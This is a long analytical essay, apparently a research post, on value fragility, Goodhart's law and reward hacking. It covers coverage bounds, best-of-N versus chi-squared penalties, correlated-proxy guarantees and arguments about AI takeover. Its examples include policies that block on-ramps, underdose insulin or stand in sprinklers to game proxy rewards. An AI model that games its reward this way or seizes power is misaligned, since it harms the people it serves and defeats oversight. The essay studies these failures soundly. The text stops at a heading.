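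The experiment shows that a model can produce excellent typical samples even though the images it scores highest look nothing like them. It doesn't show that the models had learned faces badly. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, although real sequences contain about 600. Even a perfect model of the coin would rank the all-heads sequence first. Similarly, probability is a poor measure of how good a face is once someone maximizes it.

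A score trained on people's preferences is a fairer test of the critics' view, since it is meant to measure quality. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines image generators trained to maximize such scores, some for visual appeal and some for how well the image matches the request. Across a range of reward models, the generators learned to produce visibly flawed images that scored highly. Combining several reward models only partly solved the problem. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) also describes rewards rising while people judge the images to be worse. Both papers deal with images in general rather than faces, but the problem appeared even though the generators were only fine-tuned, which is a much weaker search than looking for the highest-scoring image among all possible ones.

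The face analogy therefore supports less than the critics sometimes take it to. Grace is right that trained models rarely leave out the nose, and the odd results at the extremes don't contradict this. But the quality of typical generated faces is poor evidence that a learned score will still pick out a good image when something optimizes for it.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* adds a small extra reward model, trained on a modest hand-picked dataset to penalize these flaws, and reports much more realistic images and less reward hacking. This gives the critics some encouragement, since continued learning, as Shah proposed, can evidently repair some errors once people have noticed them. But people can spot a flawed picture at a glance, whereas they may not see the flaws in a long-term plan until someone has carried it out.

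## The pessimists' case: values must be close where the optimizer goes

Many pessimists accept that a trained proxy can be very accurate in ordinary situations. They object that a powerful optimizer will move beyond those situations, so the proxy needs to be accurate on the outcomes the optimizer finds.

### Generalization, not approximation

Wentworth, commenting on a paper by Karwowski and colleagues about imperfect reward functions, argued that Goodhart's law is "about generalization, not approximation". He grants that a proxy close to true utility everywhere is safe to maximize. But he says that in the standard real-world examples, the proxy is not even roughly right once people leave the conditions it was designed for.

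In one example, the British offered a reward for dead snakes, hoping people would kill wild ones, but people farmed snakes to collect it. In another, Soviet factories were rewarded for the number of nails they produced, so they made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Both are stock anecdotes, possibly embellished, but they illustrate the mechanism well.

Suppose a factory receives a tonne of steel. It can make 100,000 ordinary nails weighing 10 grams each, and as long as it makes only these, the number of nails is a perfect measure of useful output. If it switches to nails weighing 0.1 grams, it can make 10 million, but none of them will hold two boards together, so useful output falls to zero. A planner who checked the measure against years of past production would have found no error. More past data would not have helped, because no factory had a reason to make tiny nails until factories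 were rewarded for the number of nails they made.

One of the paper's authors replied that two reward functions can seem close under people's current behavior but diverge as optimization changes that behavior.

### Extremal Goodhart

*Embedded Agency* (2019), following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, calls this failure *extremal Goodhart*. Optimization pushes outcomes beyond the range where the proxy and the goal are correlated, into a region that behaves very differently. In *regressional Goodhart*, by contrast, the proxy is only imperfectly correlated with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone. The tallest players aren't always the best, but choosing by height still beats choosing at random.

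Suppose, for example, that true utility and the proxy follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, and a search finds an outcome whose proxy score is six standard deviations above average. Its expected true utility is then three standard deviations above average, which is half as far as the proxy score but still better than nearly all other outcomes. If the correlation is zero among the outcomes that the search can reach, the expected true utility is average, and the search has achieved nothing. *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional problem as the easiest to fix, since one can discount high scores by the right amount. The extremal problem is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as a system scales up.

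Carlsmith's argument for fragility uses the case of zero correlation. If we can infer nothing about true utility from the highest possible proxy score, we should expect the result to be about as good as an outcome picked at random. Most people would see almost no value in a random arrangement of matter. But Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, notes that someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might be fairly content with a universe full of rocks or paperclips, so this argument does not show that such a person's values are fragile.

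Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander to explain why two value systems might agree in everyday life and diverge elsewhere. Alexander suggests that moral systems agree about charity and theft because people fitted all of them to the same familiar cases. He compares the systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then end in different cities.

Total and average utilitarianism, a pair that Carlsmith mentions, show how this can happen. Total utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, while average utilitarians divide that sum by the number of people. If the population is fixed, the two views rank all outcomes identically. Now let an optimizer choose the population too:

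| World | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion people with a welfare of 1 each | 100 billion | 1 |
| 10 billion people with a welfare of 5 each | 50 billion | 5 |
| One person with a welfare of 10 | 10 | 10 |

If only the two large worlds are available, the average utilitarian's choice is worth half the best total, which is a serious loss but far from "almost nothing". Once the search also includes the one-person world, their choice is worth a ten-billionth of the best total. Perfect agreement about fixed populations was no guide to this loss, which became extreme only when the search widened.

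### Error under the optimized distribution

We need a model of the search to state the pessimists' condition exactly. Cross and colleagues define an optimizer as a rule that takes a function to optimize, an initial probability distribution over outcomes, and a number k for optimizing power, and returns a new distribution, π_k. At k = 0, π_k is the initial distribution. As k grows, the average proxy score never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to outcomes whose scores are near the maximum. The pessimists measure closeness by the average absolute error over outcomes drawn from π_k.

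One example is the *Boltzmann optimizer*, which multiplies each outcome's initial probability by e^(k × proxy score) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Consider again the railway junction, where the proxy is right about three of the four switch settings but scores the collision at 1 instead of 0. If all four start out equally likely, the results are:

| Optimizing power (k) | Average error under π_k | Average true utility |
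|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.006 |

The proxy is wrong only about the collision, and by 1, so its average error equals the probability of a collision. This error rises toward 1 even though the proxy stays the same.

Even unlimited optimization power does not always determine the error. Suppose the proxy scored the collision at 0.9, tied with the best setting. An optimizer could then settle on the best setting, with no error and a true utility of 0.9, or on the collision, with an error of 0.9 and a true utility of 0. The Boltzmann optimizer would split its probability evenly between them, for an average true utility of 0.45. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic only if every optimizer, from every initial distribution, drives true utility to its minimum. This definition excludes proxies that are ruinous under some searches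 and harmless under others.

Other researchers have looked for distances that do not require choosing an optimizer. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) bounds the regret of a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward function. Skalse and colleagues go further and bound the loss from switching between any two policies, provided the proxy does not rate the new one lower. Their bound therefore has to cover the worst such switch, even if a particular AI would never make it.

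### Closeness that depends on who is searching

If your values are within 0.01 of mine, either everywhere or in typical situations, then mine are within 0.01 of yours. Closeness where the optimizer goes lacks this symmetry because the optimizer searches using only one of the two value systems.

Carlsmith compares an agent that wants at least one paperclip with another that wants as many as possible. If both score outcomes from 0 to 1, and a million paperclips is the most anyone can make, then the maximizer makes a million and both agents score that outcome at 1, so the error is zero. The other agent might stop after one paperclip, which it scores at 1 and the maximizer scores at 0.000001, so the error is almost 1, the largest possible. How much the two value systems disagree about the outcome therefore depends on which agent is in charge.

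Carlsmith cares about this because an AI's willingness to seize power may depend on how much it would like a future run by humans. An AI could be content with the future people would build even if people would hate the one it would build, or the reverse. So the claim that an AI's values are close to ours is incomplete unless it specifies whether people or the AI would control the future.

### Explaining failure or redescribing it

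A more basic problem is that error under the optimized distribution can turn out to be regret by another name. In their continuous model, Cross and colleagues scale both functions so that each reaches 0 at its worst outcome and 1 at its best. If the AI finds an outcome x̂ with a proxy score of 1, then

error at the chosen outcome = û(x̂) − u(x̂) = 1 − u(x̂)

regret = u(x*) − u(x̂) = 1 − u(x̂)

The two quantities are equal. For a weaker search, averaging over π_k gives

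regret = average of (û − u) + (1 − average of û)

The last term shrinks to zero as optimizing power grows. On this scale, telling developers that a very powerful AI's values must be close to ours where it optimizes amounts to telling them that the outcome must be good. (If the two functions have different maximum values, as in the railway example, error and regret differ by the gap between the maxima.)

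On its own, then, the condition only redescribes failure. To explain a failure, an argument has to start from something people could know in advance and show why the search would end up somewhere bad. The nail story does this. Planners reward the number of nails, steel is limited and small nails use less of it, so anyone could have predicted tiny nails. From the snake story, we can also predict when the problem won't arise, since nobody will farm snakes if raising one costs more than the bounty.

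The arguments about human values are less complete. Cross and colleagues show that catastrophic proxies can pass strict tests, but to say how probable such proxies are, they would need a prior distribution over the functions that training might produce. The obvious choice, a prior that favors simple functions, depends on the programming language used to describe the functions. Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language (formally, of a universal Turing machine) can make a given function's probability arbitrarily large or small. Carlsmith assumes in his random-point argument that the correlation disappears, and he acknowledges that he does not say when that happens.

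The alignment researcher Alex Turner supplies part of the missing mechanism. A world that is decent by human standards takes resources that have many other uses, and most goals are best served by using them differently. This explanation predicts what an optimizer will do with the things people need, but it works best for goals that have nothing to do with people. An AI with a proxy goal that includes nearly everything people value would also have reasons to spend resources on those things, so the argument would then also have to explain where the proxy's maximum lies.

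Yudkowsky now relies less on near misses. Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* quotes him as saying that his recent book with Soares does not press the old fragility thesis very hard, because current techniques are unlikely to get that close. He expects developers to get some terms of the utility function roughly right on the training distribution, but he expects the maximum of those terms outside it to be far from where they hoped. This claim could turn out to be false, so it isn't circular, but supporting it requires evidence about how learned functions behave outside training, which the definition of closeness cannot provide.

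Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that long-term goals have to be exactly right if an AI optimizes them extremely hard. He replies that an AI can use a concept without maximizing it. Recognizing an unusual photograph of a cat probably takes a less accurate concept of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible. Similarly, an AI might use its concept of honesty to reject dishonest actions, and choose among the rest on other grounds. If it rejects any action that scores below 0.5 for honesty, scoring an honest action at 0.7 instead of 0.9 makes no difference.

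This makes many errors harmless. But if a dishonest plan would best serve the AI's other goals, a thorough search will tend to find the dishonest plans that the filter wrongly accepts. Carlsmith considers this one of the biggest difficulties for the approach.

### Turner and Wentworth on what fragility depends on

Turner had already argued, in a review of Grace's 2019 essay and the comments on it, that fragility depends on what an AI does with its values. He thought the participants were debating an underspecified claim. In his view, fragility is the sensitivity of the final outcome's value to perturbations in the starting conditions, given some dynamics that lead from one to the other. This sensitivity is undefined until someone specifies the perturbations and the dynamics.

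Perturbing the training of an AI that is learning about human values is different from perturbing the utility function of a finished maximizer. Even with the same flawed function, releasing a maximizer differs from releasing a *quantilizer*, an AI that picks at random from the best few percent of its options instead of taking the best one. So two people who agree about how far the AIs' values are from ours may still disagree about whether value is fragile, because one expects a maximizer to gain power quickly and the other expects slower progress with many limited AI services.

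Turner complained that Wentworth's comments about distance hid the dynamics. Wentworth answered that this was desirable, because it lets people study fragility once and reuse the answer in many scenarios. He would ask under which distance measures human values are fragile, rather than whether they are fragile, and then work out which measure suits each scenario. If a single AI takes over quickly, the relevant measure probably depends on what that AI treats as similar. In an economy of competing AI-run companies, outcomes with similar profits might count as close.

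Turner asked whether we still need to know the dynamics to know which perturbations will occur. Wentworth said we need only the set of perturbations, or how densely they are distributed, not the process that generates them. He then proposed a model in which an AI picks the world-state that maximizes a perturbed utility function u′, subject to constraints on which states it can reach. The question is which perturbations leave the chosen state nearly optimal under the original function u. The scenario affects the answer only through the constraints. Turner said this was basically what he had in mind, though he had not decided whether there were good theorems to find.

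Their shared model covers what an AI can reach but not how thoroughly it searches. In the example with a million options, every search uses the same proxy and the same options, yet the expected result is nearly perfect with a thousand draws and nearly worthless with ten million. One could count only the drawn options as reachable, but then the constraints would contain the information about the search that Turner wanted people to state. Wentworth is right that a distance measure can incorporate the dynamics, but someone still has to work out the dynamics to choose the measure.

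### Steep and flat directions

To illustrate what a criterion for fragility might look like, Wentworth sketched a model of true utility near the best world-state, w*. Close to a smooth peak, utility usually falls away like an upside-down bowl. If d₁ and d₂ measure how far a state is from w* in two directions, then

u ≈ u(w*) − ½c₁d₁² − ½c₂d₂²

The curvatures c₁ and c₂ say how sharply utility falls in each direction. Suppose that the best state is worth 1, that c₁ is 0.01 and that c₂ is 100. Moving 0.1 away from the peak then costs

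- ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005 in the flat direction
- ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 in the steep direction

The same small displacement reduces utility 10,000 times as much in the steep direction. The world would have to move 10 units from the peak in the flat direction to lose 0.5. Wentworth concludes that value is safe if the constraints allow movement only in directions that barely affect utility, but fragile if the AI can move the world in steep directions and its utility function is wrong in a way that shifts its preferred state along them.

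However, steepness also makes the preferred state harder to shift. Suppose the proxy equals true utility plus a slight tilt, an extra 0.1 for every unit moved in some direction. The AI moves until the extra score no longer compensates for the falling utility, which happens at a distance of 0.1/c. The results are

- a move of 10 and a loss of 0.5 in the flat direction
- a move of 0.001 and a loss of 0.00005 in the steep direction

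The order of the two losses is now reversed, so whether steep or flat directions are more dangerous depends on the kind of error. An error that shifts the target, such as a badly calibrated thermometer, does the most harm where utility is steep. Giving one good slightly too much weight instead tilts the score, which does the most harm where utility is flat, because little stops the AI from going a long way in that direction. Even if we knew exactly how strongly people care about each aspect of the world, we would still need to know something about the errors that training produces to tell whether their values are fragile.

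Wentworth says the model has a very long list of problems. A major one is that it describes only states near the peak. A mind without boredom that replays one experience forever is far from the best future, so we can't use the curvature around that future to predict how the proxy scores endless repetition.

### Distance in whose representation?

The model also assumes a way to measure displacement. Wentworth sees this assumption as the main gap in the usual fragility argument. Two outcomes that are close together in human concepts may be far apart in an AI's internal representation, and vice versa. He allows that human value may not be very fragile if human concepts define the distance, but he is confident that it is fragile under many mathematically simple measures.

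Even if human values stay fixed, the harm from an error of a given size in the AI's representation depends on whether that representation makes fine distinctions where people care about them. Suppose it stretches the steep direction by a factor of 100, so that a displacement of 0.1 in human terms becomes 10 in the AI's terms. Curvature changes with the inverse square of the scale, so it falls from 100 to 0.01, and an error of 0.1 in the AI's units reduces value by only 0.00005. If the representation instead compresses the steep direction by a factor of 10, an error of 0.1 in the AI's units is a whole unit in human terms, which is more than enough to destroy all the value.

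Shah replied that machine learning seems good at learning distance measures. He pointed out that simple handwritten rules for vision or speech recognition would be very fragile, but learned systems do those tasks well. Wentworth answered that a system can predict images well without grouping them as people do, and that only the match with human groupings matters for safety. They mostly agreed about trees. Shah predicted that vision models with richer training data would learn roughly the human concept of a tree, and Wentworth accepted this but did not expect the same for values.

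He gave several reasons. A tree is a recognizable cluster among possible arrangements of atoms, and knowing about such clusters helps a system predict what it will observe. But he thought a system could predict the world perfectly well without attributing agency or values to anything in it. Values also depend on situations that never occur, and people disagree about values much more than about trees.

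The argument about prediction is weak for language models, because predicting what people write requires knowing a lot about what they value. Carlsmith makes the related point that training on human writing plausibly gives AI systems human-like concepts of honesty and helpfulness early on. The hypothetical situations are a bigger problem, since human writing contains few careful judgments about futures that nobody has imagined. Wentworth adds that nobody knows what the correct human measure of distance is, even in human terms, so he doubts that people could tell an AI that has learned it from one that has not.

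## How average error grows as the search leaves familiar situations

Critics of the fragility argument can measure a proxy's average error on familiar situations, but pessimists want to know its average error on the outcomes an optimizer selects. An inequality relates the two averages using one other number, which measures how far the optimizer has moved from familiar situations.

### Coverage

With D for the reference distribution and π for the AI's selections, as before, the ratio π(x)/D(x) is how many times more often the AI picks outcome x than the reference distribution does. *Coverage* is the average of this ratio over the AI's own choices:

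C = average of π(x)/D(x), with x drawn from π

If the AI behaves like the reference distribution, the ratio is 1 everywhere and C is 1. If it picks at random from the top 1% of outcomes, as a quantilizer might, each of those outcomes is 100 times as likely as under the reference distribution, and C is 100. If it always picks one outcome that turns up once in a million reference samples, C is a million. The name is a little confusing, because a high number means the reference distribution covers the AI's choices badly.

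Now let e(x) be the proxy's error at x. The average absolute error on the AI's choices is the sum of π(x)|e(x)| over all outcomes. Multiplying and dividing each term by √D(x) gives

Σ π(x)|e(x)| = Σ [π(x)/√D(x)] × [√D(x)|e(x)|]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the square root of the first factors' summed squares times the square root of the second factors' summed squares. Therefore

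Σ π(x)|e(x)| ≤ √(Σ π(x)²/D(x)) × √(Σ D(x)e(x)²)

The first sum on the right is C, and the second is the mean squared error under D. In words:

average error on the AI's choices ≤ √(coverage × mean squared error on familiar situations)

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and the root-mean-square error on familiar situations is 0.01. With a coverage of 100, the average error on the AI's choices can be at most 0.1. With a coverage of 10,000, the limit is 1, the largest error possible on this scale, so the inequality no longer constrains the error.

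The limit can be reached. Imagine a proxy that is wrong by 1 in one familiar situation out of 10,000 and exactly right in all the others, which makes its root-mean-square error 0.01. An AI that seeks out only the bad situations has a coverage of 10,000 and an average error of 1. But a proxy that is off by 0.01 in every situation has the same root-mean-square error, and its error stays at 0.01 wherever the AI goes. The inequality has to allow for both proxies, since it uses nothing about them except the mean squared error. (Squaring gives rare, large errors more weight than the plain average does. The proxy that was wrong about one option in a million had a mean absolute error of 0.000002, but a root-mean-square error of 0.002.)

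Coverage can grow quickly over a long plan. Suppose a plan consists of 235 independent choices between two options. The reference distribution picks each option half the time, while the AI picks its favorite 60% of the time. The coverage of a single choice is 2 × (0.6² + 0.4²) = 1.04. Coverages of independent choices multiply, so the coverage of a whole plan is 1.04²³⁵, or about 10,000. The guarantee is then no longer useful for the whole plan, even though no single choice looks unusual. It remains useful if a plan's score is the average of the scores of its separate choices, because one can then apply the inequality to each choice, where the coverage is still 1.04.

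### A loss that no method can avoid

A small error on the chosen outcome does not guarantee a good result, since the AI may have missed something better. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out what this implies for language models. In its setting, a base model produces candidate answers to a prompt, and an imperfect reward model scores them. An algorithm may draw any number of answers and use their scores and their probabilities under the base model to decide which answer to return. Its regret is how far it falls short of a benchmark way of answering with coverage C*.

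They prove that every such algorithm does badly in some case. For any C* of at least 16 that the base model permits, some combination of true reward, reward model and benchmark makes the algorithm's regret at least

¼ × √(C* × mean squared error)

If the root-mean-square error is 0.01 and the benchmark has a coverage of 10,000, a loss of a quarter of the scale is unavoidable, even with extra computation.

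A simple case shows where the loss comes from. Option A is familiar and worth 0.5. Option B turns up once in 100 reference samples, and the proxy also scores it at 0.5, but its true utility is either 0.6 or 0.4. The root-mean-square error is 0.01 in both cases, because an error of 0.1 occurs 1% of the time. The AI sees the same scores in both cases, so it has to choose the same way. Picking A loses 0.1 if B is worth 0.6, and picking B loses 0.1 if B is worth 0.4. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case average loss to 0.05, which is the lowest possible.

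### Why more candidates can make things worse

Best-of-N can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was under the base model, because an answer has to turn up among the N draws before it can win. Its coverage is therefore at most N, and the average error on its choices is at most √(N × mean squared error). This is one of two terms in the upper bound that Huang and colleagues prove for best-of-N. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

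regret ≲ C*/N + √(N × mean squared error)

The trade-off is the same as in the example with a million options. As N grows, the first term, the loss from seeing too few good answers, shrinks, while the second, the loss from overrated answers, grows. With a C* of 10 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the terms are as follows (the omitted factors change the numbers but not the general shape):

| Candidates (N) | Loss from too few candidates | Loss from errors in the scores | Total |
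|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret itself rises with N, since a rising upper bound doesn't prove that it does. In these cases, regret grows roughly as √(N × mean squared error), even though a good benchmark with low coverage exists. They add that a developer may have no way of knowing at what N performance starts to decline, particularly since that point can differ between prompts.

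Whatever N is chosen, there is a case in which best-of-N loses roughly ε^(2/3), where ε is the root-mean-square error, while a better method would lose only about ε. If ε is 0.001, best-of-N loses about 0.01 and the better method about 0.001. Best-of-N's loss depends on ε in the same way as the better method's when the benchmark never gives any answer a much higher probability than the base model does. This condition is stricter than low coverage, because the largest ratio between the two probabilities can be enormous while the average ratio stays small.

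### Charging the AI for leaving familiar ground

The weakness of best-of-N is that a single number controls both how widely it looks and how far it departs from the base model. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that separates the two. It aims for the distribution of answers that maximizes

average proxy score − β × ½(coverage − 1)

In their convention, ½(coverage − 1) is the *chi-squared divergence* from the base model. β sets the penalty for each unit of this divergence.

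To produce the best distribution, the algorithm finds a threshold λ, discards every answer that scores below it, and multiplies the probability of each remaining answer by (score − λ)/β. Suppose the base model gives four equally likely answers with scores of 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. If β is 0.2, the threshold is 0.55, and the algorithm returns the answer scoring 0.9 about 44% of the time and the one scoring 1 about 56% of the time. If β is 0.02, the threshold rises to 0.92 and the algorithm always returns the top answer, as a maximizer would.

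In practice the algorithm draws N answers from the base model and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through the answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the base model. Drawing more answers brings the output closer to the target distribution, and β keeps that distribution from moving further from the base model. So the algorithm's performance will not fall below a certain level, however large N becomes.

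With the right β, its regret is at most a constant times √(C* × mean squared error), which matches the loss no algorithm can avoid. The right β depends on the benchmark's coverage and the reward model's error, and a developer may know neither. Even a badly guessed β still gives a guarantee that holds as computation increases, which best-of-N doesn't offer. The more common KL penalty, which grows more slowly for extreme departures, also lacks this guarantee.

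### Results on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on harder mathematics and chemistry questions. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem with each base model, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from those answers. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With OASST, a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, the accuracy of best-of-N first rose with N and then fell, while its scores for the chosen answers kept rising.

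The following figures give the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base model with 8,192 candidates, using OASST and ArmoRM, the strongest of the four reward models.

| Base model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, chi-squared penalty | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
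| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the weak reward model, picking the top answer out of 8,192 was worse than taking one at random for all four base models. The penalty removed this harm and left gains of up to about 5%. With the strong reward model, picking the top answer did no harm, and the penalty reduced Mistral-7B's improvement by about ten percentage points. The penalty was ahead by up to three points with one of the two reward models of intermediate size, and the methods were within about a point of each other with the other.

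The comparison somewhat favors the penalty, because the researchers picked the best β for it but held best-of-N at 8,192 candidates. They report that the two methods perform similarly when N is also well chosen. They suspect this is because each answer is simply right or wrong, which puts best-of-N in the favorable case where the largest ratio is no bigger than the average one. They expect a wider gap on tasks such as writing proofs, where the quality of the reasoning matters as well as the final answer.

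Huang and colleagues also examined how each reward model scored right and wrong answers to one GSM8K problem. ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one, so with a large enough sample, best-of-N would always answer that problem correctly. ArmoRM still made errors, and coverage still grew with N, but the errors were below the top of the ranking and so did not affect the choice. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may be too pessimistic in such cases.

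### Proxies that correlate with the goal

All this assumes that the proxy and true utility share a scale and that the error between them is small in familiar situations. Many proxies don't meet that condition. Average traffic speed, for example, is in different units from commuting time, but a planner may still find it useful. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the situations that some reference policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. The reference policy might be ordinary human driving or a language model before anyone optimizes it. The two rewards may differ by any amount in situations that this policy never reaches.

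They then define *reward hacking* as occurring when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. They deliberately exclude two cases. Optimizing the opposite of the true reward isn't reward hacking, because the opposite was never a reasonable proxy. A policy that gets mediocre results from a good proxy isn't reward hacking either, provided it does at least as well as the reference policy.

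In one traffic simulation, self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. When everyone drives normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. A policy trained to maximize average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation under normal driving gave no information about this case.

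Their guarantee comes from the same inequality as before. Let r be the correlation, and measure the gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)(C − 1))]

C is the coverage of the situations and actions that the AI encounters over time. Suppose r is 0.8. If the proxy reward rises by 1.8 standard deviations and C is 5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.75. If the proxy reward rises by 4 and C is 101, the lower bound on the change in true reward is −2.5, so the new policy might be much worse than the one it replaced.

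An AI can always keep the right-hand side at zero by copying the reference policy, so a developer who maximizes it will not end up with reward hacking. But the developer may not gain anything either. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the right-hand side positive, and another where maximizing the right-hand side leads to the best possible policy.

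It matters that C covers the situations an AI reaches as well as the actions it takes in them. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave patients slightly less insulin than the reference policy because its proxy reward penalized the cost of insulin. Each dose looked normal, but over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a very broad class of penalties that apply only to unusual actions cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward.

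They tested chi-squared penalties on traffic, diabetes and three other environments. The first was a pandemic simulation whose proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns. In the second, they trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one in place of true reward. The third was a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and diabetes. Higher is better.

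| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy always did worse than the reference policy without a penalty and better than it with one. In traffic and diabetes, the penalized policy achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only about 11%, so avoiding harm there meant giving up most of the possible benefit. Penalizing only unusual actions brought no improvement over the reference policy in the pandemic or diabetes environments.

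These results are favorable in that the table uses, for each type of penalty, the strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who needs a proxy because the true reward is unknown could not choose the strength that way.

### Preparing for the worst goal that fits

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) treat the uncertainty about the true reward more directly, by considering every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. For each policy, they find the reward function in this set that gives it the lowest score, and they train the AI to make that lowest score as high as possible.

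They solve the inner problem exactly. With the true reward again in standard deviations, and g for the gain in proxy reward, the worst possible gain in true reward is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(C − 1 − g²)

The new part is the g² under the square root. Part of the AI's departure from the reference policy goes directly toward outcomes with higher proxy scores, and the correlation already fixes how the true reward changes with those scores. An adversary can exploit only the rest of the departure. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.8 and a coverage of 5, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.75 to about 0.92. With a proxy gain of 4 and a coverage of 101, it rises only from −2.5 to about −2.3. The tighter bound therefore helps most where the AI has stayed close to familiar behavior. More mathematics can't improve the bound much further, because this formula is the exact worst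 case for the given correlation, gain and coverage.

The correlation places no limit on the true reward in situations the reference policy never visits, so the worst case is unboundedly bad. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited such situations in some environments. The method relies on a second network to estimate how unusual each situation is, and that network had not been trained enough to do this accurately. Training the network for longer made these visits much rarer.

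In the same five kinds of environment, their policies had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method's and stayed competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case rewards are not very surprising, since the policies were trained for exactly that case. In traffic and pandemic control, the researchers also scored each policy on 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlations. Their main method had the highest average and the least variation over a wide range of correlations, which is better evidence because the policies had been trained at one fixed correlation. However, the worst-case scores leave out any run that reached a situation the reference policy never visits, and those runs would worry a pessimist most. The researchers report the frequency of those situations separately.

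A developer also has to supply the correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in diabetes. They note that nobody has a principled way to choose the correlation. A second version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out some bizarre worst cases. This version's advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature that the developers had not listed.

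### How far the guarantee reaches

These theorems support the critics in one respect, because accuracy measured on familiar situations does carry over to an AI that makes limited departures from them, and a developer can calculate the limit. To keep the average error below t with a root-mean-square error of ε, coverage must stay below (t/ε)². If ε is 0.01 and t is 0.1, the limit is 100, and a proxy ten times as accurate raises it to 10,000. Human judgments of the AI's own outputs can also serve as a new reference distribution, which brings coverage back to about 1 until further training changes the AI's behavior. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use human comparisons in this way and note that correcting a proxy's rewards in a few places may be enough to restore the best behavior.

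Pessimists can reply that the guarantee is too weak to be useful in the very cases that worry them. An AI that settles on outcomes found once in a trillion reference samples has a coverage of a trillion. To keep its average error below 0.1, developers would need a root-mean-square error of one ten-millionth.

They would also have trouble confirming it. By the earlier calculation, after n flawless tests we can be 99% confident that the frequency of errors is below about 4.6/n. Since no error exceeds 1, the mean squared error is then also below 4.6/n, and the average error on the AI's choices is below √(4.6 × C/n). To bring that bound down to 0.1, n has to be at least 460 times the coverage, C. That is 46,000 flawless tests for a coverage of 100, which a company could manage, but 460 trillion for a coverage of a trillion. The number of tests needed still doesn't depend on how many situations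 there are, but it does depend on how selectively the AI chooses among them.

These bounds describe the worst case, in which the errors are arranged to do as much damage as possible, so a bound too loose to guarantee anything does not mean that disaster is likely. The proxy that is off by 0.01 everywhere would remain accurate even at a coverage of a trillion, and so would one whose large errors all underrate bad outcomes. But an AI searching for high proxy scores favors outcomes that the proxy overrates. How much harm this does depends on how large the rare overestimates are compared with the real differences in value among the best outcomes, and neither coverage nor mean squared error measures this.

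## Whether rare errors are large enough to dominate

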